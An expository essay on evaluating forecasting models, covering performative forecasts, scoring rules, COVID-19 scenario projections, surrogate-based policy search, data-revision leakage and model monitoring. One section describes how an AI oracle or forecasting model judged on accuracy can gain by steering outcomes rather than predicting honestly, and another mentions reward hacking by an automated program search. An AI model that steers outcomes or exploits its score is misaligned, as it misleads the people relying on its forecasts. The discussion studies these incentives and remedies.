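A *performative forecast* changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. For example, if a model forecasts 300 heat-related hospital admissions on Thursday, the city may respond by opening its cooling centres. If only 120 people then go to hospital, the forecast was wrong, but it may have saved lives. A forecast of 41°C for the same day is not performative, because it has no effect on the temperature. Forecasts of epidemics, inflation, shortages and traffic can all be performative.

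Economists noticed the problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself, which is true of some forecasts but not all.

### When no forecast is correct

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which every forecast is wrong. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a COVID-19 wave is above 0.5. Social distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any forecast of 0.5 or lower makes it 1. More data would not help, because even a forecaster who knows exactly how the epidemic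 and the officials behave cannot announce a correct probability.

The trouble comes from the sudden jump at one half. Suppose people respond gradually instead, so that a forecast of f makes the true probability

0.8 − 0.6f

A forecaster who ignores the response and announces 0.8 will see waves only 32% of the time. A forecast of 0.5 is *self-consistent*, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, because the reaction lowers the true probability to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

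In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by plotting the true probability against the forecast inside a square, with a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In the social distancing example, the curve jumps over the diagonal, so no self-consistent forecast exists.

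A health agency could reach the self-consistent forecast by retraining. Suppose it covers many towns, announces one probability for all of them each season, and uses the share of towns that had a wave as its next forecast. If its first forecast is 0.8, the next ones will be 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, each 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before. Retraining works only if people don't react too strongly. If the true probability were 1.1 − 1.2f (limited to between 0 and 1), 0.5 would still be self-consistent, but each new forecast would be 20% further from it than the last. The agency would end up announcing 0 and 1 in alternate seasons and be completely wrong every time.

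### A correct forecast can be a bad one

With the self-consistent forecast of 0.5, each town has a 50% chance of a wave. A forecast of 0.8 would be wrong but would lower the chance to 32%, and a forecast of 1 would lower it to 20%. An agency that cares more about preventing illness than about its forecasting record therefore has a reason to exaggerate. This probably wouldn't work for long, because the formula holds only if people keep trusting the forecast after many false alarms.

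Even in the example with no correct forecast, a forecaster can look calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can randomize forecasts can always achieve calibration, however abruptly people respond. In the social distancing example, the forecaster could toss a coin each season to choose between announcing a 50% and a 51% chance of a wave. Officials ignore the 50% and act on the 51%, so a wave comes in about half of all seasons. The forecasts then look well calibrated to anyone who treats 50% and 51% as practically the same. But whether officials prevent a wave depends on the coin toss, whereas announcing 100% every season would prevent every wave, even though the forecast would always be wrong.

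Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest squared error of any available forecast. Suppose, for example, that a forecast is self-fulfilling because customers hoard a medicine in proportion to the forecast chance of a shortage, so that the true chance always equals the forecast. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all calibrated, but the 50% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25, while the other two have none. An agency that announces 50% will still see shortages in half of its towns, so it will find no reason in the data to change its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. Accuracy is also no basis for choosing between 0% and 100%, although the first leads to no shortages and the second to shortages everywhere.

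### Forecasting each action separately

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy called a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate prediction for each action officials might take. In their example, the predictions are that a wave is certain without social distancing and that none will occur with it. Both stay true whatever officials decide. Climate projections for different emissions paths have the same form.

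A conditional forecast solves the problem if it affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that no weaker conditions guarantee that a correct forecast exists when we know only which variables influence which.

Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose a health agency forecasts many cases if schools stay open. Worried parents may respond by keeping their children at home, and cases will then be lower than forecast even though the schools stayed open. The agency can add attendance to the forecast's conditions, but each condition that officials don't control makes the forecast harder to use.

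The other failure affects any model that learns the effects of policy from past decisions. Suppose half of all epidemics are severe, and officials act in 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones. Acting cuts the chance of a wave from 90% to 50% in a severe epidemic and from 20% to 10% in a mild one. Waves will then occur in 46% of the epidemics in which officials acted and 27% of the others. A model that learns these frequencies will predict that acting makes a wave more likely, although acting in every epidemic, rather than in none, would lower the overall chance from 55% to 30%. Adding severity to the model's inputs solves the problem, but only if somebody measured severity at the time.

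### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has made conditional forecasts since December 2020. In a typical round, the organisers and health officials choose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set a high and a low value for each. Several teams then project cases, hospitalisations and deaths for all four combinations, 3 to 12 months ahead, and the hub pools their results. Officials can influence vaccine uptake but not the variant, so including the variant as a separate factor separates errors about the virus from errors about the policy.

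In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) compared 14 public rounds of projections with what happened. They could check 19 of the 28 factors that the scenarios made assumptions about. For 14 of those 19, the true value fell between the low and high assumptions most of the time. New variants were the main difficulty. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made one further round obsolete before the hub could publish it.

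To judge the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to reality and dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. In the 31% of projections that remained, the hub's 95% intervals contained about 80% of hospitalisation outcomes, compared with 42% for the median team. The hub's pooled projections scored 39% better than a forecast of no change, but 41% worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, which used much more recent data. The hub correctly predicted growth in only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising.

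If the assumptions matter as much as the models imply, the scenario with the most realistic assumptions should have produced the best projections. It did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, a scenario with the wrong assumptions gave more accurate projections, perhaps because errors in the assumptions and the models offset each other.

An official choosing between policies mostly needs to know the difference between two scenarios. Howerton and colleagues say they did not evaluate this, which is very hard to do because the country follows only one policy at a time.

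The 2024–25 projections show why the difference matters. In *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared three vaccine recommendations before a federal committee discussed them in June 2024. They projected that, if the virus changed quickly, recommending the vaccine to high-risk groups would prevent 76,000 hospitalisations compared with no recommendation, and recommending it to everyone would prevent 104,000.

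The country recommended vaccination to everyone. Weekly deaths fell inside the models' 95% intervals about as often as they should, but the projected timing was wrong. The models projected the main wave for December and January, but a large wave peaked in August and the winter wave was small. Loo and colleagues reply that the value of their projections lies in comparing recommendations, which is a good answer for many errors. If the models overestimated hospitalisations by 20% under every recommendation, the estimated benefit of vaccination would also be 20% too high, but the ranking of the recommendations would not change.

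An error in timing is more serious. The scenarios assumed that the new vaccine would arrive on 1 September, in time for a winter wave. A vaccine arriving then could not protect people who fell ill in August, so the true benefit may well have been smaller than projected, although slightly higher uptake than the models assumed would have offset some of this. In the hub's 19th round, the start date became one of the choices. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that starting a campaign for everyone in late June instead of mid-August would prevent 15,000 more hospitalisations. The 95% interval runs from −3,000 to 33,000, so an earlier start may have no benefit.

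### Does accuracy reward steering the world?

A forecaster can improve its score by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. Writers on AI safety have discussed this mostly for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a widely trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. They worry that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to choose whichever forecast leads to the most predictable future, whether or not that future is good for anyone.

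#### What proper scores reward

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out what proper scoring rules reward when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an event would have probability p if nobody forecast it, and the true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast f:

true probability = αf + (1 − α)p

If a medicine shortage has p = 0.7 and α = 0.4, an honest forecast of 70% leaves the probability at 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises the probability to 82%, with an expected squared error of 0.18. The exaggerated forecast scores better even though it makes a shortage more likely.

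Chan proves that, for every strictly proper score, the forecaster can score better by misreporting unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Whether it helps to overstate or understate depends on how people respond. If voters stay at home because a forecast calls their candidate a near-certain winner, the race tightens, and the forecaster scores better by understating the candidate's lead.

Conditional forecasts don't remove this incentive. In an example Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, policy A succeeds half the time and policy B a quarter of the time, and officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads them to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A dishonest one gives A a 20% chance and B a 25% chance, so officials choose B. The forecast for B is correct, the expected squared error falls to 0.19, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was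 false because A is never tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general.

#### What training rewards

These results concern a forecaster who chooses each forecast to maximise the score. Whether a trained model learns to behave this way depends on where its training data come from.

Training on an archive doesn't reward a model for steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome. When AIFS trains on the weather of 1987, its output affects the loss only through the forecast, because the recorded weather is fixed. Rubi and Johannes accept this, but point out that such an archive also contains no case in which a prediction affected its outcome. A model that reports its honest estimate and a model that would steer if it could might therefore fit the archive equally well. They also give a reason to expect the honest model,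 which is that a steering model has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best, and this second step doesn't improve its score during training.

The worry seems very weak for the models in this field, because neither AIFS nor the ECB's forest model has any information about its readers. The argument applies better to a language model that makes forecasts, since its training text includes a lot about how people react to news.

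The usual method of retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced doesn't reward the model for steering them either. If the agency that forecasts medicine shortages announces 100% one year and then uses each year's observed frequency as its next forecast, its later forecasts will be 82%, 75%, 72% and so on towards 70%, the honest value. They move away from the forecast with the best score because each round of training treats the latest records as fixed.

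Steering does pay when developers select models by their live results. Suppose the agency gives each region a different version of its model and keeps the version with the lowest error in its own region. The version that always announces 100% will beat the honest one, by 0.18 to 0.21. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error into its error under current conditions and the change that comes from altering those conditions. They call the two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. If the honest forecast sets the current conditions, the split for the exaggerated version is

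0.18 = 0.30 − 0.12

Under current conditions the model performs much worse than the honest version, and it outscores that version only by influencing the decisions based on its forecasts. It needs no goal and no knowledge of its readers, because the agency's selection is enough to produce this behavior. Reinforcement learning with live accuracy as the reward would have the same effect.

#### Removing the reward

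The agency can avoid the problem by testing new versions without publishing their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes discuss a similar proposal for training, in which developers hide a small random share of forecasts until the outcome is known and train only on those. This leaves much less training data, and in an epidemic it means withholding warnings. It can also fail if another team publishes a similar forecast, because people will react to that one.

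Changing the score is another option. Chan suggests paying a forecaster a fixed salary with penalties for misreporting, but admits that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm. Boeken and colleagues start from the fact that when the true probability is q, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can reduce it by steering. If the agency estimates that term and subtracts it, the honest shortage forecast scores 0, which is better than the exaggerated forecast's 0.03. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast. An agency that covers many towns can get them, but a single national epidemic provides only one outcome.

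Even this score doesn't penalise the false forecast about policy A, because nobody tries policy A. For such cases, Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen policy turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy.

### Searching for the best policy

Once a model can predict the result of each policy, an agency can have a computer try thousands of policies and pick the one with the best predicted result. A surrogate is fast enough to make this possible, but the search also favours policies that look better in the surrogate than they would be in practice.

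Suppose an agency compares n policies, each of which would really prevent 1,000 hospital admissions. The surrogate's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The agency picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The chance that all n errors are below z standard deviations is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single error is. The derivative of Φ(z)ⁿ gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

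s × ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density. The table gives the results, with the last column for s = 100.

| Policies compared | Average overestimate for the winner | Admissions the winner appears to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 1,150 |
| 100 | 2.5s | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 1,320 |

The surrogate's estimates are unbiased for each individual policy, but its estimate for the policy the search selects is on average far too high. In this example, the search gains nothing because every policy prevents 1,000 admissions.

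Searching does help when some policies really are better than others. If their true effects also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the policy that looks best among 1,000 appears to be 4.6s better than the average policy but is really about 2.3s better. The agency should therefore expect only half the improvement that the surrogate predicts.

The errors will probably be larger for some policies than for others. Suppose 900 of the policies resemble past ones and have s = 100, while the other 100 are unlike anything in the training data and have s = 300. If all 1,000 are equally good, the largest error among the unfamiliar policies will average about 750, and the largest among the familiar ones about 320. The policy with the best predicted result will therefore almost certainly be an unfamiliar one, for which the surrogate is least reliable.

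Retesting the winner removes the overestimate if the errors in the new test are independent of those in the search. For an emulator, the obvious new test is to run the original simulator.

### Replaying a climate search in the simulator

In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues searched for climate policies using an emulator of CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model that converts emissions of 40 gases and particles into a global temperature. CICERO-SCM takes almost half a second per simulated year, which is too slow for a search with millions of steps. The fastest versions of the emulator are about 1,100 times faster.

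The emulator learned from 20,000 emissions paths. Lassen and colleagues let emissions growth in these paths vary by up to 7.5% a year from a standard scenario, but the policies in the search could change it by at most 5%. This sensible precaution kept the search within the range of the training data.

In the search, simulated countries chose each year from 2016 to 2050 how much to spend on cleaner energy, lower methane emissions, better land use and adaptation, and learned from the resulting costs and climate damage. In a small version with four identical countries, the team could train the countries with either the emulator or CICERO-SCM itself, and both led to the same policies. This is the most direct test possible, but the case was easy because only energy policy had a useful effect, and it cost almost nothing compared with the damage it prevented. Even a fairly poor emulator might have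 led to the same policies.

A version with ten different countries was too slow to train with the simulator, so Lassen and colleagues instead took 1,000 emissions paths that came up during training and replayed them in CICERO-SCM. They did the same for the small version. The table shows the typical temperature error for three designs of the emulator.

| Emulator | Error on test data (°C) | Error on replayed paths, 4 countries | Error on replayed paths, 10 countries | Rank agreement, 10 countries |
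|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.997 |
| LSTM | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.990 |
| TCN | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | 0.982 |

Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) is 1 if the emulator and the simulator put all the paths in the same order, and 0.99 if they disagree on the order of one pair in 200. The TCN's error was three times as large on the paths from the four-country search as on ordinary test data, so relying on a test set alone can understate the error. All of these errors are still tiny. With an error of 0.0004°C, picking the best of 1,000 equally good paths would overstate the result by only about 0.001°C.

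The replay therefore gives good evidence that the emulator was accurate where the search went, but weaker evidence about the choice of policy. The ranking used only temperature, whereas the countries also had to weigh the cost of their policies. The sample also included paths from early in training, and telling a bad path from a good one is easier than ranking the best few. Lassen and colleagues do not claim that training with the simulator would have produced the same policies.

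The team also used a single setting for how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and a replay in CICERO-SCM can't show whether that setting is right.

### Scoring epidemic policies inside the learned model

The agency has a harder problem when its surrogate learned from real records, because it has no simulator to go back to. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this problem. A language model proposes epidemic policies for US states, and a second network, the *world model*, predicts what each policy would do to cases, hospitalisations and deaths. The system turns the results into written lessons, which the language model uses in later proposals.

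In the main result, for the Omicron wave in early 2022, the world model predicted that EpiWorld's policies would lead to 59% fewer hospitalisations over eight weeks than the policies states actually followed. The figure for the best competing method was 38%. The methods had used the same world model to develop their policies, so these figures measure how good each method was at finding policies that score well in the model, not how many people would have stayed out of hospital.

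Memon and colleagues recognised the problem and checked for it where they could. They had also trained a world model on output from an epidemic simulator, so they ran the policies from all six methods in that simulator. The table shows the reduction in hospitalisations compared with the historical policy.

| Method | According to the world model | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL | 8.2% | 8.0% |
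| ADIOS | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| EpidRLearn | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| EpiWorld, language model only | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| EpiWorld with fixed tools | 17.8% | 19.6% |
| EpiWorld with tools and lessons | 22.0% | 25.5% |

The ranking stayed the same, and the world model slightly underestimated the best policies. This is good evidence that the search did not exploit the world model's errors in that setting. But the setting was favourable, because policy in the simulator is a single number with five levels and a fixed effect on transmission, and the test states faced the same disease and the same kinds of policy as the training states.

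The Omicron test was much harder for the world model. It had learned from the Alpha and Delta waves and had to predict the effects of combinations of 13 kinds of measure against a new variant. People may also respond differently to policies that no state has tried (the Lucas critique). Memon and colleagues say that predictions for untried combinations rely on extrapolation. When they trained five versions of the world model, the 95% intervals from the five contained only 73% of hospitalisation outcomes.

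Another of their experiments shows how much the best policy depends on conditions. Lessons from the Omicron wave, when stricter measures achieved little, made the system respond too weakly to a simulated first wave in a population with no immunity. Outcomes were 12% worse than without the lessons.

The search tends to make the 59% too high. The records could make it too low, because states often tightened their rules when an epidemic was getting worse, which makes strict rules look less effective than they are. Training a second world model on the same records and scoring the policies there would reduce the error from the search, but both models would share the bias in the records. To measure that bias, researchers would need cases in which the rules changed for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, such as a court striking down a mask mandate.

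## How models are tested before and during use

A test can overstate a model's skill by giving the model information that forecasters did not have at the time. A prominent case involves Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software. A language model rewrites a program, ERA runs and scores the new version, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. Aygün and colleagues (2025) applied ERA to six scientific problems in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

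One of the problems was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. ERA's forecasts had a mean weighted interval score (WIS) of 25.9, which was 11% better than the 29.1 scored by the ensemble from the CDC's hub. Hub ensembles are hard to beat, and the CDC's influenza ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*.

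### Forecasts from revised data

Hospitals report some admissions late and correct others, so the count for a given week can change for weeks afterwards. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for last week and later raises the figure to 100, and this week's count is 105. A forecaster who predicts this week's count by repeating last week's will be off by 45 with the first figure and by 5 with the revised one.

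The teams in the hub had only the first figures, but ERA's programs made their forecasts after the season had ended, using the revised figures. This is *information leakage*, in which a test gives a model information it would not have in real use. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained ERA's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest available count was later revised. A ratio below 1 means ERA did better than the CDC ensemble.

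| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ CDC ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA had no advantage where the data barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations account for 20% of the total difference in scores. In those nine, the early counts were far off, and the CDC ensemble's WIS was 189, compared with 88 for ERA. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the difference, and holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

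Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The middle rows of the table fit this conclusion less well, since ERA was already 8% better where revisions were between 1% and 5%. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts both by percentage revision and by the number of admissions added or removed. ERA had no advantage where the change was at most 1% or where it was at most one admission. These two groups probably contain quite different forecasts, because a change of at most one admission is most common in small states and quiet weeks, while a change of at most 1% is more likely in large states. This makes it less likely that ERA lost its advantage only because weeks with small revisions were easy and no model could do much better than another. Running ERA's programs again on the counts available each week would settle the question more directly.

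Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they ignored differences in the data available at the time, but they argued that the improvement reflected better forecasting. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee asked to see the forecasts where ERA's advantage was largest, in case the advantage was due to luck, and Aygün and colleagues added plots of the forecasts. In some of the paper's supplementary plots, the CDC ensemble's forecasts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico start at a level that doesn't match the data just before them, which Bracher and Funk recognise as a sign of revised data. None of the referees mentioned revisions in their reports.

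### The same system in real time

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues entered a revised version of the system in the hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). This was a *prospective test*, meaning that the team recorded its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so later revisions could not affect them.

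The new system's ensemble consistently matched or beat the hubs' own ensembles. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that it had the best average score of the season for all three diseases. By February, the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed Google's model among the contributors to its influenza forecasts.

The evidence for influenza and COVID-19 is more independent than the evidence for RSV. Google Research (2026) says that Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Reich is also a consultant on the project and an author of the paper, but there is little room for bias because the team submitted its forecasts in advance and the outcomes are public. RSV had no public leaderboard, and the ranking came from Google's own analysis.

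The leaderboards also score forecasts on the logarithms of admissions, whereas the 11% came from raw counts, so the two results are not directly comparable. When a computer writes the model, its search keeps whichever program scores best, even one that exploits a weakness in the score. AI researchers call such exploitation *reward hacking*. In experiments on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a log scale prevented it.

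Bracher and Funk accept the real-time result and see no conflict with their own. The new system combines several programs, whereas the old one selected just one, and rankings change from season to season. The 11% figure therefore gets no support from the success in 2025–26, but the leakage in 2024–25 doesn't show that ERA forecasts poorly.

A prospective test is slow, however, and covers only the conditions that occur during it, such as one respiratory season's set of waves. When developers can't wait, the next best option is to rebuild the data as they stood on each forecast date, and epidemiologists have archived earlier versions of their data for this purpose. Economists need the same precaution, because statistical offices revise their estimates of growth for years. The problem is milder for weather models. ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at midnight UTC uses observations from up to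 nine hours later, so test forecasts that start from ERA5 have a slight advantage over live ones.

### Adequate for what?

Climate scientists can't wait until the 2060s to test a projection for that decade, so they have had to think harder about what a test on past data can establish. In "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. That would require a closed system, in which every relevant fact is given, as in a mathematical proof. A model of the atmosphere, which is an open system, depends on inputs and assumptions that scientists know only partly.

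A model can agree with observations because its errors cancel. Suppose a climate model's soil is too wet, which cools summer afternoons by 1°C, and it has too few clouds, which warms them by 1°C. The model matches today's temperatures. In a drier climate, the soil dries out both in the model and in reality, so the first error disappears and the model becomes 1°C too warm. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that passing a test only partially confirms a model, and that passing more numerous and more varied tests confirms it further.

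The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in "Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View" (2020) that, since no model is right in every respect, evaluators should ask whether a model is *adequate for purpose*, or good enough for a stated use. This depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on the model. For example, a city that has to call in staff at 6 a.m. can't use a forecast that arrives at noon, even if it is accurate. On this view, a good test result is evidence that a model is adequate only to the extent that an inadequate model would probably have done worse.

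Schmidt and colleagues apply this idea to climate emulators. They say a useful emulator should address a task somebody needs done, perform it reliably and be easy for other researchers to run. Under their checklist, developers should say in advance what improvement the emulator should bring, and state when nobody should trust it. Extra detail alone doesn't count as an improvement. A finer rainfall map, for example, is useful only if it places the rain more accurately. They also suggest testing the final result that users care about. An emulator for a heat plan could pass if it led to the same number of cooling centres as the simulator it replaces.

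Few emulators have reached the stage of informing official decisions. Schmidt and colleagues sorted 60 papers that cite the emulator ACE2. Of these, 33 only mention it, 12 use it as a benchmark, 8 introduce new models and 5 are reviews. The remaining two apply it to practical problems, one to study how tropical cyclones form and the other to estimate very rare heat and rainfall. Both are research, so none of the 60 papers describes an official using ACE2 to make a decision.

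### What the first comparison of AI climate models tested

AIMIP, the comparison of learned climate models by Henn and colleagues, shows how much the choice of test matters. Most of the learned models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, but the comparison covers only years that the learned models could train on. The GFDL-CM4 runs end in 2014, as does the training period that AIMIP's rules allow. The learned models were also trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4's developers did not tune it to that dataset. On later years, the learned models' errors were generally larger. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) uses more physics-based models but has the same problem, because those models' standard runs also end in 2014.

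AIMIP also included a test like Zhang and Merlis's, with the sea surface 2°C or 4°C warmer everywhere. Land should again warm more than the sea. The table shows those results alongside the models' performance on 2015 to 2024, a decade left out of their training.

| Model | Extra warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the whole ocean is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Fairly accurate | Warms more than the sea |
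| DLESyM | Fairly accurate | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Fairly accurate | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1 | Too little | Cools |
| cBottle | Too little | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Too little | Cools |

The three models that missed the recent warming are also the three that cool the land. Six designs are too few to establish a rule, and DLESyM had seen part of the test decade in training. Still, the unseen decade seems to have been an informative test. Results on the training years were less informative, since cBottle's map of temperature trends for 1979–2014 was among the better ones.

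ArchesWeather passed the historical test but left out the extra warming of the land. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* also concludes from AIMIP that good performance on the historical climate is necessary but insufficient. A city could reasonably use ArchesWeather to study last decade's weather but reject it when planning cooling centres for the 2060s.

### What banks check

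Banks use models to set prices and estimate losses, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money, so their supervisors publish guidance on using models carefully. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued it jointly, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts:

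- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design. Reviewers examine the assumptions, the choice of data and the evidence from development. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they can study which inputs drive its output or compare it with other models.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened, using limits on acceptable error that the bank has set.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as customers, markets and data change.

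The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. Many weather and epidemic models get expert criticism, but the critics often lack the standing to get the models changed. For example, Bracher and Funk could show that a published result was wrong, but they had no authority over anyone who might use the model.

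Two other ideas in the guidance apply well to surrogate models. A sound and accurate model can still carry a high risk if somebody uses it for the wrong purpose. A bank should also assess its models together as well as individually, because models that depend on the same data can fail at the same time. For example, weather models trained on ERA5 tend to fail together in record-breaking weather.

The result of an outcomes analysis also depends on whether it combines outcomes or checks them separately. In August 2025, the CDC predicted that the combined winter peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV would be within 20% of the previous season's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. The forecast was therefore good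 for planning a hospital's total beds but not for stocking drugs for a particular disease.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. A health agency facing a new virus would need a similar exception.

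The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving, but its principles apply to other kinds of AI. It would clearly cover a commercial bank's use of a random forest that forecasts inflation, like those used by central banks. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a diffusion model such as GenCast, which forecasts weather but uses the same technique as many image generators, because the guidance doesn't define "generative". A bank that used GenCast to estimate flood losses would do well to validate it either way.

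### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Once a model is in use, the earliest warning comes from its inputs, because the user can check them before the model makes a forecast. The simplest check is whether any input falls outside its range in the training data.

This alarm would go off constantly if it covered the whole world's weather. In the earlier study of record-breaking weather, an average of about 220 grid cells on land broke their monthly heat record at each check in 2020. A useful alarm has to focus on the region and variables that matter to a particular decision.

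Checking inputs one at a time also misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose a climate emulator takes two inputs, ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, and they have a correlation of r = 0.9 in the training data. Let u and v be their distances from average, in standard deviations. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, is

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

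If both inputs are one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1, which is ordinary. If the ocean input is one standard deviation above average and carbon dioxide is one below, D² is 20. For normally distributed inputs, a value that high would occur about once in 22,000 cases. An alarm that checks each input separately would not go off in either case.

Even a perfect alarm for unusual inputs misses extraordinary outcomes that follow ordinary inputs, such as a weak tropical storm growing stronger than any in the training data. It also misses any change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

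Ensemble spread is a poor substitute for an input alarm, as the close agreement among the wrong forecasts of Hurricane Lee showed.

### Running scores

The next check is to keep scoring the forecasts as outcomes arrive. *Recent scores* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, does this for COVID-19 admissions. It plots each model's average weighted interval score over the last eight weeks and how often outcomes fell inside the 50% and 90% intervals. It can limit the comparison to forecasts that all the teams made, because a team that submits only easy forecasts would otherwise look better than it is. A separate section shows the states with the largest data revisions, where recent scores may still change.

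How quickly such a check would catch a failing model depends on its alarm rule. Suppose a health agency follows one state and sounds the alarm if at least three of the last eight weekly outcomes fall outside the 90% interval. If the model is well calibrated and the weeks are independent, this happens by chance 4% of the time. If the intervals have deteriorated to contain only 60% of outcomes, the alarm sounds 68% of the time, so the agency would miss a failure this serious in almost a third of eight-week windows.

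The alarm also comes late. For forecasts made four weeks ahead, the eighth outcome arrives 11 weeks after the first bad forecast, when a wave may already be over. Tracking many states provides more data, but less than the number of states suggests, because cases in neighbouring states tend to surge at the same time.

Evaluators need to score forecasts separately for each *regime*, such as rising and falling epidemics or ordinary and hot days. Defining the regimes by what forecasters knew in advance avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

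Published figures on how often people detect failing forecast models are hard to find. Published detection rates usually measure something else. For example, *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* reports that its system detected 98% of outbreak onsets and 97% of peaks when it ran live in the 2024–25 season, but these figures don't measure how often anyone would notice that the system itself had stopped working.

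### A second model and a rule for switching

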